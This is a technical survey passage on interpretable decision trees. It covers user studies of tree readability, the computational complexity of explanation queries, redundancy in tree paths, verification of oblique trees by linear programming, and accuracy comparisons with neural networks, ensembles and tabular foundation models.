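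In a study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 people rated ICCTs as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. This is limited evidence that the trees are readable, because neural networks are hard to read and the ratings measure how well people think they understand a model.

The user study in *Editable XAI* measured understanding directly. Its 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, came from many disciplines at one university. Their three tasks were to predict whether a person has a high income, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease. The AI was a small neural network, which the software presented as a tree with at most four levels and 16 leaves. Each test in the tree used one of four or five named features.

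Fifteen participants could only read the tree. Fourteen could edit it, and the edited tree then became the AI. The other fourteen could edit the tree and also ask the software to improve it by training. For each task, all participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 cases, first without the tree and then with it in view. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions before and after participants saw the tree.

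| Task | Reading only | Editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 → 77.1 | 80.6 → 87.5 | 81.4 → 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6 → 61.9 | 82.5 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 → 74.4 | 89.2 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 93.9 |

The group that could only read often failed to follow the trees, even though the trees met nearly every condition for readability. These participants answered between 62% and 77% of the questions correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Following the tree correctly would have given about 97%, which is how often the trees agreed with their networks. On house prices, the tree hardly helped.

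The participants' comments suggest this may be because they relied partly on their own expectations instead of working through the tests. One objected that the tree gave a lower price to houses with more bedrooms, when "logically it should be high". Another concentrated on features that seemed to matter repeatedly. The study's design encouraged this, because everyone had first studied a guideline rule, and the researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data with different patterns. Participants also had only 50 minutes for all three tasks, including the ratings and interviews.

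Both editing groups did much better, but this doesn't prove that editing makes a given tree easier to read. These participants were predicting an AI based on rules they had just written, and they were right in more than 80% of cases before they saw the tree. Their trees were also closer to the guideline rule that everyone had studied. Turning a hand-edited tree into the guideline rule took 3.1 changes on average, compared with 6.6 for a tree edited with AI help and 13.7 for a tree that participants could only read. A stronger test would have people predict an AI from a tree of the same size that someone else had edited.

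Editing also lowered the AI's accuracy on data like its original training data, from 78.9% to 59.8% when participants edited by hand and to 69.9% when they had AI help. On data that matched the guideline rule, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 71.4% with editing by hand and to 75.7% with AI help. AI help cut the average editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes, and participants accepted about 90% of the suggested changes.

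*Editable XAI* also reports an earlier study of 14 people, most of whom preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when the guideline rules were more accurate. One participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. Even a test on a named feature may therefore be hard to follow if the reader finds the test's direction implausible.

The trees in *Editable XAI* and in the ICCT study had one feature per test, so neither study provides evidence about oblique trees. Huysmans and colleagues included oblique conditions in rules but not in trees. Marton and colleagues defend single-feature tests by citing a textbook's claim that people cannot comprehend explanations with more than three dimensions at once. If that is right, people might still understand a test with two or three features, but not one with 117 weights.

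Panda and colleagues, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, report accuracy and size for their oblique trees, but they did not ask anyone to follow a decision. Their results therefore can't show when people do better with a few tests that each combine several features and when they do better with many tests that each use one. In the running example, the choice is between T2 and a staircase of thresholds. T2 looks easier, but the answer could be different with forty features and unfamiliar units.

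## Which questions about an encoded tree can be answered quickly

A tree that is too large for a person to read may still be easy for a program to analyse. A program can visit all 1,024 leaves of a full tree of depth 10 in a fraction of a second. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question about a decision, if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class.

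### Three questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues study models with yes-or-no features and two classes. Suppose a lock opens for anyone who has either a master key or both a badge and a code. A decision tree for this lock tests for the key first, then the badge, then the code. The lock opens for a person who has all three.

- **Smallest change:** how few features would have to change to flip the decision? The answer is two, because the person would have to lack the key and also lack the badge or the code.
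- **Sufficient reason:** which feature values fix the decision whatever the other features are? Having the key is one such reason, and having both the badge and the code is another.
- **Share of completions:** if we know only some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to the same decision? If we know only that the person has a badge, there are four ways, and the lock opens in three of them.

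A program can find the smallest change that switches the class by scoring each node, working from the leaves to the root. A leaf scores 0 if it holds the other class and infinity if it holds the same class. Every other node's score is the smaller of its two branch totals. A branch's total is the score of the node it leads to, plus 1 if the branch disagrees with the input. In the lock tree, the code test and the badge test both score 1, and the root scores 2.

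The program computes the share of completions in the same way, except that it averages the two branches wherever the feature is unknown. If only the badge is known, the code test gives ½, the badge test returns the same value, and the root averages ½ with 1 to get ¾. Both methods visit each node once, and both require that no path tests the same feature twice. Deleting repeated tests ensures this.

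### How hard the questions are in general

The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues. The first column covers decision trees and free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that their branches can rejoin.

| Question | Trees and diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
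| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Share of completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which it can check a counterexample in polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the program could solve any NP problem in a single step. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions that such a check would accept. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves a complete problem from any of these four classes.

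ReLU networks are hard to analyse because they can compute any logical formula. On inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and the leaf unit used earlier to combine the ramps computes AND. A method that could analyse every ReLU network quickly could therefore do the same for every logical formula.

A linear classifier is easy to analyse because one can rank its features by how strongly each supports the decision. The k strongest features are the best candidates for a reason of size k and the best ones to flip. Counting is harder because it amounts to counting how many subsets of a list of numbers sum to less than a limit.

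This last result matters for encoded trees because a linear classifier is an oblique tree with a single test. Computing the share of completions is easy for an axis-aligned tree of any size, but #P-complete for a single oblique test over yes-or-no features. Exact counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, and a fast approximation exists for any weights. For ReLU networks, exact counting remains hard even with small weights, and Barceló and colleagues show that no comparable approximation exists under standard assumptions.

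Trees and linear classifiers each do better on one question, so the comparison does not rank them overall. Barceló and colleagues do not present computational complexity as the definitive meaning of interpretability, and they note that their analysis concerns the worst case.

### Minimal reasons and smallest reasons

A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any of its features makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. For the person with all three items, "badge and code" is minimal but not smallest, because "key" alone is also sufficient.

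Finding a minimal reason in a tree is easy. The program starts with all the features and tries dropping each in turn, restoring it if the decision is no longer fixed without it. The result depends on the order, since dropping the key first leaves the badge and the code, while dropping the badge first leaves only the key.

The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because it must rule out every leaf of the other class with as few features as possible. The lock stays closed at two leaves, "no key, no badge" and "no key, badge, no code". The person differs from the first in the key and the badge, and from the second in the key and the code, so a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each of these two sets. Choosing as few features as possible while including at least one from every such set is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard in general. Barceló and colleagues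 prove that it remains hard for the sets that come from trees.

The sets themselves are easy to list, because each leaf of another class gives at most one set. Each set also describes a way to change the decision, although some may include more changes than necessary. Here, the lock would close if the person lost either the key and the badge or the key and the code.

### Useless tests on a path

The conditions on a path always determine the decision, since they determine the leaf, but some of them may be unnecessary. For example, a tree for "x1 or x2" might test x1 first. For the input (0, 1), the path is then "x1 = 0, x2 = 1", although x2 = 1 is enough. The tree needs the test of x1 to classify (0, 0) and (1, 0) correctly, but x1 = 0 does not help explain the decision for (0, 1). Testing x2 first would cause the same problem for the input (1, 0).

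*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that some functions make paths with redundant tests unavoidable. To compute "x1 or x2 or … or xm", a tree must keep testing features until one of them is 1. Whatever the order of the tests, one path has m − 1 answers of 0 followed by a 1, although the last answer alone is a sufficient reason for the output.

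They then measured how often paths contain unnecessary features, using 67 public data sets and two programs for growing trees. IAI (Interpretable AI) is designed to grow readable trees, and they limited its trees to depth 6. ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) had no such limit, and its trees were often deeper. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI trees and 46.9% of those in ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary feature. These paths covered 20.1% of the possible inputs for IAI trees and 37.7% for ITI trees.

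An earlier paper on the same problem, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), gives separate figures for individual data sets:

| Data set | IAI: paths | IAI: redundant | ITI: paths | ITI: redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 56 | 8% | 433 | 61% |
| Recidivism | 53 | 28% | 306 | 53% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 12 | 50% |

Larger trees have more redundant paths on the first two data sets, but the small mushroom trees show that size is not the only cause. Making a tree as small as possible doesn't eliminate redundant paths either. In four published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. These programs minimise the size of the whole tree, which doesn't guarantee that each path is minimal.

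Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too strong for shallow trees, because a person can read their paths quickly even when some features are redundant. On most of the IAI data sets they list, a redundant path has between a sixth and a third more features than it needs, or one or two extra features on a path of at most six tests.

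The saving can be large in deep trees. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, but five or six features are enough to determine the decision. Izza and colleagues count seven redundant features for each necessary one. However, the data have only 21 features, so many of the tests must repeat a feature, and the true ratio is at most 16 redundant features to 5 necessary ones.

Removing the redundancy takes polynomial time. For each feature on the path, the program tentatively lets it take any value and searches the tree again. The search follows both branches at a test of a free feature, but only branches compatible with the original path at a test of a fixed feature. If the search reaches a leaf of another class, the feature has to stay. The time for one path is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. In the experiments, processing a whole tree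 took 0.06 seconds on average for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

This method keeps the path's conditions instead of the input's exact values. If the path requires an age above 26.5, the reason for a 40-year-old is "age above 26.5", not "age 40", so it applies to everyone on that path. But a shortened reason is harder for a person to check than the full path. They can check the path by following it, but to confirm that x2 = 1 is enough, they have to look at the rest of the tree.

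### Oblique trees with real-valued features

In an axis-aligned tree, one can easily check whether a leaf is compatible with a set of fixed feature values, because each feature can be compared separately. In an oblique tree, the tests on a path can share features, so one has to consider the tests together.

Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Tractable Explaining of Multivariate Decision Trees*, show that checking whether fixed features are a sufficient reason is still fast if the features are real numbers. Each path is a list of linear inequalities, and fixing a feature adds a linear equation. Testing whether any input meets all of them means solving a linear program, which standard software does in polynomial time. The check solves one linear program for each leaf of another class, and the fixed features are a sufficient reason if none of these programs has a solution.

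We find a minimal reason by dropping features one at a time and repeating the check each time. For the earlier MNIST tree with 780 features and 256 leaves, this takes at most 780 × 255 = 198,900 linear programs, each with eight inequalities from the path. A computer can manage this, even though a single path in that tree is too long for a person to read.

In the running example, the input (5, 1) reaches leaf D and gets class 1. The leaves of the other class are A and C:

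| Value kept | Can the input reach A? | Can the input reach C? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 5 | No, A needs x1 < 3 | Yes, for example at (5, 6) |
| x2 = 1 | Yes, for example at (2, 1) | No, C would need x1 > 3 and x1 < 2 |

Neither value is enough by itself, so the only sufficient reason contains both features.

The answer changes if the features have limits. Suppose x2 cannot exceed 4. With x1 = 5, leaf C requires x2 to be above 4, so it cannot be reached, and x1 = 5 is now a sufficient reason. Such limits are also linear inequalities, so they fit into the same program. They are especially important for tests with many features, because without limits a single free feature with a non-zero weight can give a test either outcome, so a reason may have to include nearly every feature.

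Linear programs can also find the smallest change if we measure the total amount the features change, instead of counting how many features change, as the earlier version of the question did. They find the nearest point in each leaf of another class, and we pick the closest of these points. From (5, 1), reaching A takes a change of just over 2 in x1, while reaching C takes a total change of just over 3.

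### What changes with yes-or-no features

A linear program can return fractions even when the features are yes-or-no. If the path to a leaf requires x1 + x2 to be above 0.3 and below 0.7, the program may propose x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, but no yes-or-no input reaches this leaf. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the 2023 paper, stresses that the fast method for oblique trees depends on real-valued features.

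With yes-or-no features, even checking a sufficient reason becomes hard. The proof by Carbonnel and colleagues turns any list of conditions into a chain of tests, one for each condition. An input that fails any test goes to a leaf of class 1, and an input that passes them all reaches the only leaf of class 0. For an input of class 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason if the class is 1 whatever the features are, which is true exactly when no input satisfies all the conditions at once.

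The conditions can be clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", which an oblique test can express as x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) − ½ > 0. Deciding whether any input satisfies every clause in such a list is NP-complete even with only three features per clause, so sparse tests do not guarantee fast answers.

With large weights, it can be hard to decide whether any input gets a given class, even when the tree has only two tests. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, and the tests check whether the weighted sum is above k − ½ and whether it is above k + ½. If the leaf between these boundaries is the only one with class 0, an input can get class 0 only if some of the weights add up to exactly k. Deciding whether any do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

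Some questions remain easy when the tests are restricted. Carbonnel and colleagues completely classify the difficulty for any fixed, finite set of test types over yes-or-no features. One easy family includes all tests on at most two features and tests of the form "at least two of these three". Adding a test such as "at least two of these four" makes the problem NP-complete. With whole-number features, the problem is also easy if each test adds or subtracts at most two features without other weights. All three tests in the running example have this form, so its questions would remain easy if x1 and x2 were whole numbers.

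The linear program is still useful when the exact question is hard. If it has no solution with fractions allowed, no yes-or-no input can reach the leaf. A reason that passes this check is therefore valid, though it may contain unnecessary features. Integer programming solvers can settle the remaining cases, often quickly, but they are not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

In the 2026 paper, Carbonnel and colleagues also tested whether trees from an easy family are useful in practice. Each node in these trees tested a combination of two threshold conditions, such as "fewer than three seats or low safety". On 47 data sets, trees of this kind with depth up to 5 had an average accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary trees with depth up to 7. They averaged 17.3 nodes instead of 52.4, and their explanations averaged 3.2 features instead of 3.3. Carbonnel and colleagues chose the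 two depths to make the explanations similar in length, so the reduction in nodes is the more informative result. At least for two-feature tests, more compact trees do not have to be harder to analyse.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

A reason that fixes the decision for every completion can be long, so one might accept a shorter reason that preserves the decision for, say, 95% of completions. In an axis-aligned tree, a program can quickly check whether a given set of features meets such a target, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard to find for decision trees.

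Dropping features one at a time no longer works, because fixing another feature can lower the share. Suppose a lock opens for a person who has a badge and a code but no key. If we fix none of the features, the lock opens in five of eight cases. If we fix only the missing key, it opens in one of four. The empty set therefore meets a 60% target, but the set containing only the key does not. A program that stops when no single feature can be dropped may miss a smaller set that works.

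*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) identifies two types of trees for which the problem becomes tractable: monotone trees, and trees in which each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree.

### What knowing the tree adds

All these questions are hard in the worst case for ReLU networks in general, but they need not be hard for one that encodes a tree. The hardness theorems apply to methods that must work for every network, and a program that is given the tree does not need such a method.

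A DTSemNet network with 1,023 tests encodes a tree with 1,024 leaves. A program given the tree needs to consider only those leaves, while a general-purpose solver given only the weights and ReLU units may have to consider an enormous number of on-off combinations. Recovering the tree takes almost no work, because the fixed wiring lets us copy the tests directly back into a tree. For an ordinary network, we would first have to extract a tree, which can be exponentially large. The DTSemNet network loses this advantage if training has changed its wiring.

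Fewer questions can be answered quickly as we add trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines this effect. In the direct approach, a program checks every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 4,096 combinations, but 100 such trees have 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. A random forest is as easy to encode as a single tree, but the encoding does not make the forest easy to analyse.

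### Comparing and verifying whole trees

Some questions concern every input rather than one decision. After retraining an encoded tree, for example, we may want to know whether any decision has changed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, study how to decide whether two trees always give the same answer. A simple method is to check whether the regions overlap for each pair of leaves, one from each tree, that give different answers. For two oblique trees with 1,024 leaves each and real-valued features, this takes at most about a million linear programs. Any overlap also gives an input on which the trees disagree.

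The same method can prove a safety rule. Suppose the running example must assign class 1 whenever x1 is above 6 and x2 is below 4. Leaf A requires x1 < 3, which contradicts the rule's first condition. Leaf C requires x2 > x1 − 1, so x2 would have to be above 5, which contradicts the second. No input covered by the rule can reach either leaf of class 0, so these two checks prove the rule for infinitely many inputs, which testing the network on examples cannot do.

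This is an old reason for using trees to control machines. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network policy. VIPER runs the current policy, records the situations that arise, and labels each with the network's preferred action. It then resamples these data so that situations where a bad action would do more harm appear more often, and trains a new tree with CART. After repeating this several times, it keeps the best tree.

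Proving a rule about a single action takes one pass over the leaves, but proving that a machine stays safe over time also requires a model of how it moves. If each step of that model is linear, every sequence of leaves gives a separate linear program. But the number of sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. A tree with 16 leaves has over a trillion sequences of ten steps, although many of them may be impossible.

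VIPER's tree only approximates the original network, so a proof about the tree does not apply to the network, and one has to deploy the tree to benefit from the proof. If a network encodes a tree exactly, a proof about the tree also covers the network, provided that the software handles ties as the tree does and rounding does not change the outcome of a test.

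## Accuracy compared with opaque models

Single decision trees are often considered less accurate than opaque models. Whether they are depends on how the tree is trained, what it is compared with, and whether it is still small enough to read. Published comparisons often cover only one of these points. For example, if an oblique tree trained by gradient descent is more accurate than a CART tree, the training has improved, but the comparison doesn't measure the tree against large ensembles, and the tree may be too large to read.

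### Better training against greedy growing

Panda and colleagues compared DTSemNet with CART and Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) on 14 small classification data sets, using the best tree height up to 4 for each method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of them.

| Data set | Features | DTSemNet | TAO | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical Recognition | 64 | 93.3 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
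| Balance Scale | 4 | 90.2 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 91.4 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Avila Bible | 10 | 62.2 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Wine Quality Red | 11 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| Wine Quality White | 11 | 53.5 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 77.1 |

Over all 14 data sets, DTSemNet leads CART by 8.0 points on average, and Optical Recognition alone contributes 2.9 of them.

Some of the near ties are due more to the data than to the trees. In the standard version of Blood Transfusion, about 76% of the donors did not give blood in the month the model must predict. A model that always predicts "no" would therefore be about 76% accurate, and none of the trees does much better.

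Panda and colleagues ran DTSemNet themselves but copied the scores for CART, TAO and the evolutionary search CRO-DT from Costa and colleagues, who introduced CRO-DT in 2024. They describe TAO as a method for oblique trees, yet its scores here look like those of axis-aligned trees. On Balance Scale, DTSemNet reaches 90.2% with two levels of oblique tests, while TAO gets 77.4% with four, close to the 77.8% of CRO-DT's axis-aligned trees. TAO and CRO-DT are also within a point of each other on Optical Recognition. Costa and colleagues probably ran TAO in its axis-aligned form, in which case the table understates the accuracy TAO can reach with oblique trees.

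TAO does much better on the eight larger data sets. Its scores there come from the 2018 paper that applied it to sparse oblique trees. The CART scores come from Karthikeyan and colleagues, and the CART trees had no fixed height.

| Data set | Height | DTSemNet | TAO | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 4 | 68.60 | 68.41 | 57.53 |
| Connect4 | 8 | 82.03 | 81.21 | 74.03 |
| MNIST | 8 | 96.16 | 95.05 | 85.59 |
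| SensIT | 10 | 84.29 | 82.52 | 78.31 |
| Letter | 10 | 89.19 | 87.41 | 70.13 |
| Average of all eight | | 87.6 | 86.6 | 79.2 |

DTSemNet is 8.4 points more accurate than CART, and TAO is 7.4 points more accurate. TAO already provided most of this improvement in 2018, without sending a gradient through the tree. DTSemNet adds about one point of accuracy and trains faster. On MNIST it took 306 seconds, compared with a reported 1,200 seconds for TAO on a similar machine.

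The results are similar for regression trees with linear models in their leaves. DTSemNet with Top-k selection had a lower error than TAO on four of five data sets, by about 3% on average, while TAO had the lower error on Abalone. Panda and colleagues could not compare against TAO on ten other data sets because neither its results nor its code was public.

Copied scores can also differ. For CART on CTSlice, Panda and colleagues list an error of 5.78, whereas Li and colleagues list 2.69 in their hinge-tree comparison. Both figures come from earlier papers, which may have split the data or limited the trees differently. CART's error is 5.3 times DTSemNet's 1.09 using the first figure and 2.5 times using the second.

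Mao and colleagues compared their ReLU+Argmin tree with 14 other methods and report an average improvement of 7.54% over CART. Their conference slides include results at fixed tree depths on a group of regression data sets, which help explain where such gains come from. The table gives R² on new data, in percent.

| Depth | CART (greedy, axis-aligned) | OC1 (greedy, oblique) | GradTree (gradient, axis-aligned) | ReLU+Argmin (gradient, oblique) |
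|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 38.5 | 70.1 |
| 4 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 51.5 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 77.9 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 73.1 |

OC1, which uses oblique tests without gradient descent, is never more than two points better than CART. GradTree, which uses gradient descent with axis-aligned tests, is worse than CART at every depth here, although it did slightly better in the classification study described earlier. Only combining oblique tests with gradient descent gives a large gain, presumably because a greedy search rarely finds good oblique tests and a better search does little for an axis-aligned tree at these depths.

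ReLU+Argmin's lead over CART shrinks from 24 points at depth 2 to 5 points at depth 12. Comparing trees of equal depth favours oblique trees. If each method uses its best depth, ReLU+Argmin explains 79.0% of the variation at depth 4 and CART explains 69.8% at depth 8, a difference of 9 points. An oblique tree can be as large as an axis-aligned tree even though it is shallower. With 49 features and one number per leaf, a full oblique tree of depth 4 and a full axis-aligned tree of depth 8 both contain 766 numbers. With more features, the oblique tree is larger.

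### Single trees against neural networks

The adaptive neural trees discussed earlier are close to ordinary networks. In their original soft form, they beat DTSemNet on six of the eight larger data sets, but their average lead over all eight is only 0.6 points. The largest gap is on MNIST, where DTSemNet makes about twice as many errors. A weighted sum of pixels is a poor way to recognise a shape that can shift or slant, and the convolutional layers in the neural trees are designed to handle such changes.

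*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* compares trees with a neural network on artificial data before turning to bridges. The data set has 10,000 points with two features and four classes, separated by curved boundaries. The greedy trees were limited to 16 leaves, while the trees trained by gradient descent had 64.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
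| Axis-aligned tree, greedy | 57.10% |
| Oblique tree, greedy | 59.75% |
| Soft tree | 90.35% |
| The same soft tree, hardened | 83.10% |
| Annealed soft tree, hardened | 91.80% |
| Neural network | 97.80% |

The annealed tree, once it has thresholds, is a hard oblique tree like the greedy one, but it scores 91.80%. So 32 of the 38 points between the greedy oblique tree and the network come from greedy training and the limit of 16 leaves, which the experiment can't separate because it changes both at once. The paper attributes the low scores of the two greedy trees to interpretability. This may be partly right even for those 32 points, because a tree with 64 leaves is harder to read than one with 16.

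The network is still 6 points more accurate than the soft tree with about the same number of parameters (472, compared with 445). On these data, at least, the tree form itself seems to reduce accuracy.

Soft trees can also match strong ensembles. Shamir (2025) found similar AUC values for two kinds of soft tree and for XGBoost, which combines many trees. On clinical data, all the methods except the ordinary decision tree gave comparable results. The comparable methods included logistic regression, a readable model that applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the features.

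### Ensembles and tabular foundation models

The usual opaque models for tabular data are boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs. Papers on trees sometimes don't distinguish between a single tree and an ensemble. Panda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Grinsztajn and colleagues to say that decision trees often outperform neural networks on tabular data. The study tested tree ensembles, and Marton cites it for their success.

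Tabular foundation models are newer networks, already trained on many other tables. They take the labelled examples and the new cases together and predict the missing labels without further training.

TabArena is a public benchmark that compares these models on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053 candidates. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art results, 30 of the tasks are binary classification, 8 are multiclass classification, and 13 are regression. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists the benchmark's methods, which include boosted ensembles, random forests, linear models and seven foundation models, but no single decision tree.

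We can therefore only guess where a single tree would rank. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena's official ratings from June 10, 2026. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win ten times for every loss. A tuned random forest is rated 1,171, about 260 points below boosting, and a tuned linear model is rated 962. By the Elo formula, boosting should beat the forest in about 82% of comparisons and the linear model in about 94%. An ordinary decision tree would probably rate below the forest, since the forest averages many such trees.

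A well-trained oblique tree might do better than that. According to the abstract on Mao and colleagues' laboratory page, their single tree beats a classic random forest by 2.01% on average, though the official conference abstract omits this claim. Even if the result holds on TabArena's data sets, the tree would still be less accurate than boosting.

Foundation models have since overtaken boosting. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks on which the newest foundation models win about 83% of the time. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports further progress on TabArena.

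However, ratings and win rates record which model is more accurate but not by how much, so a model that is 0.1 points better on every data set would win every comparison. *TabTune* (2025) puts the advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, although the averages it gives (85–88% against 83–86%) suggest about 2. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found gains of typically less than one point on four data sets, and the foundation models needed far more computing resources. XGBoost took 5 to 19 milliseconds to make predictions for a whole batch of test examples, while one of the foundation models needed more than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

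So the top-ranked models often win, but by small margins. This means a readable model could rank low without losing much accuracy. Measuring the loss for an encoded tree would require running DTSemNet or ReLU+Argmin on the same data splits as the leading models and reporting the difference in accuracy for each data set.

### Rewards on control tasks

Trees compare better with networks on small control tasks. The table gives the average rewards that Panda and colleagues measured on six tasks (higher is better). For each task, they trained five policies per method from different random seeds and ran each policy for 100 episodes. VIPER has no results for the last two tasks.

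| Task | Tree height | DTSemNet | Network | ICCT | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 500 | 496 | 499.95 |
| Acrobot | 4 | −82.5 | −84 | −88.6 | −83.9 |
| LunarLander | 5 | 252.5 | 245 | −85 | 86.7 |
| Zerglings | 6 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 4 | 282.5 | 276.1 | 255.6 | – |
| Bipedal Walker | 7 (ICCT: 6) | 325.4 | 315.3 | 301.3 | – |

DTSemNet matches or beats the network on every task. On LunarLander, its lead of 7.5 is small compared with the network's standard deviation of 14.5 between seeds, so with five policies each, the two perform about equally. The lead is much clearer on Zerglings, a task from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the standard deviations are 2.1 and 0.2.

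The networks in this comparison are very small, because Panda and colleagues gave them about as many trainable parameters as the trees. A full tree of height 5 for LunarLander's eight features has 279 parameters in its tests. The comparison is fair for models of that size, but we can't tell from it whether a larger network would get a higher reward. The tasks are also small, with at most 32 input features.

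VIPER and ICCT both build axis-aligned trees and do badly on LunarLander with fixed actions. Landing well depends on speed relative to height and tilt relative to rotation, which single-feature tests can only approximate. VIPER's tree copies a network but loses most of the network's reward on this task.

Panda and colleagues write that VIPER performs comparably to DTSemNet on LunarLander, but with more than 1,300 leaves instead of 32. Their table, however, gives VIPER a score of 86.7 and DTSemNet 252.5. The text and the table may refer to different trees, since the table fixes the height at 5, which allows at most 32 leaves. If so, an axis-aligned tree can fly the lander well, but only when it is too large to read.

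Marton developed another method for axis-aligned policies, SYMPOL (Symbolic On-Policy Reinforcement Learning), which trains a GradTree-style tree on experience that the tree itself generates. SYMPOL has no final copying or hardening step that could reduce performance, so Marton describes the result as interpretable reinforcement learning without information loss.

This phrase refers only to the step from the trained policy to the deployed one. However it is trained, a policy with single-feature tests may still get less reward than an oblique tree or a network. Panda and colleagues did not test SYMPOL, so their table does not compare it directly with DTSemNet.

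Marton also showed a use for SYMPOL's readable policies. In a case study on a small grid world, the tree helped to detect goal misgeneralisation, where an agent does well in training but has learned a different goal from the intended one. Training rewards cannot reveal this problem, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal earns as much as one pursuing the right goal.

### Whether there has to be a trade-off

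Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simpler ones on structured data with meaningful features. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

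An analyst who can read a model may notice a wrong label or a badly defined feature, correct it, and train the model again. After several rounds, the readable model may be more accurate than an opaque one that nobody could check. Benchmarks don't measure this effect because their data is fixed in advance.

Rudin also gave a reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. Suppose the best model for a problem has error L*. The Rashomon set contains every model with an error of at most L* + ε, where ε is the extra error we can accept. If this set is large and varied, at least one of its members is likely to be simple.

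The argument is most convincing when outcomes are noisy. On the white wines in the first table, the three methods build different trees but all score between 52.0% and 53.5%. However, a large set may contain no readable model, and the argument does not show how to find one if it exists. Finding the best small tree is NP-hard, as explained earlier, and the usual method can miss good readable models. On Optical Recognition, CART reached only 53.2%, while CRO-DT reached 65.2% with axis-aligned trees under the same height limit of 4.

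When a network beats a readable tree, the gap includes both the accuracy lost by requiring a readable tree and the accuracy lost because training didn't find the best one. The measured gap is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy lost to readability, relative to that network. This weakens some of the evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and readability, though a more accurate opaque model could widen the gap.

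Recent results for other readable models support Rudin's view. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) add up a separate curve for each feature, which a person can inspect, plus small tables for some pairs of features. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had an average AUC of 0.9080 on 24 real data sets, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM. On 16 synthetic data sets, EBMs did better than both boosted ensembles in the comparison.

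However, the EBMs had an average of 2,278 components on the real data and 4,765 on the synthetic data. Each curve may be easy to read, but the whole model is not small. RuleFit, which combines short rules in a weighted sum, had only about 94 to 140 components. On the synthetic data, it was more than thirty times smaller than the EBMs, and its AUC was 0.006 lower (0.9289 against 0.9350).

Other readable models sometimes do better than trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. On regression tasks, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. This is unsurprising, because a tree with constant leaves has to approximate a smooth curve in steps.

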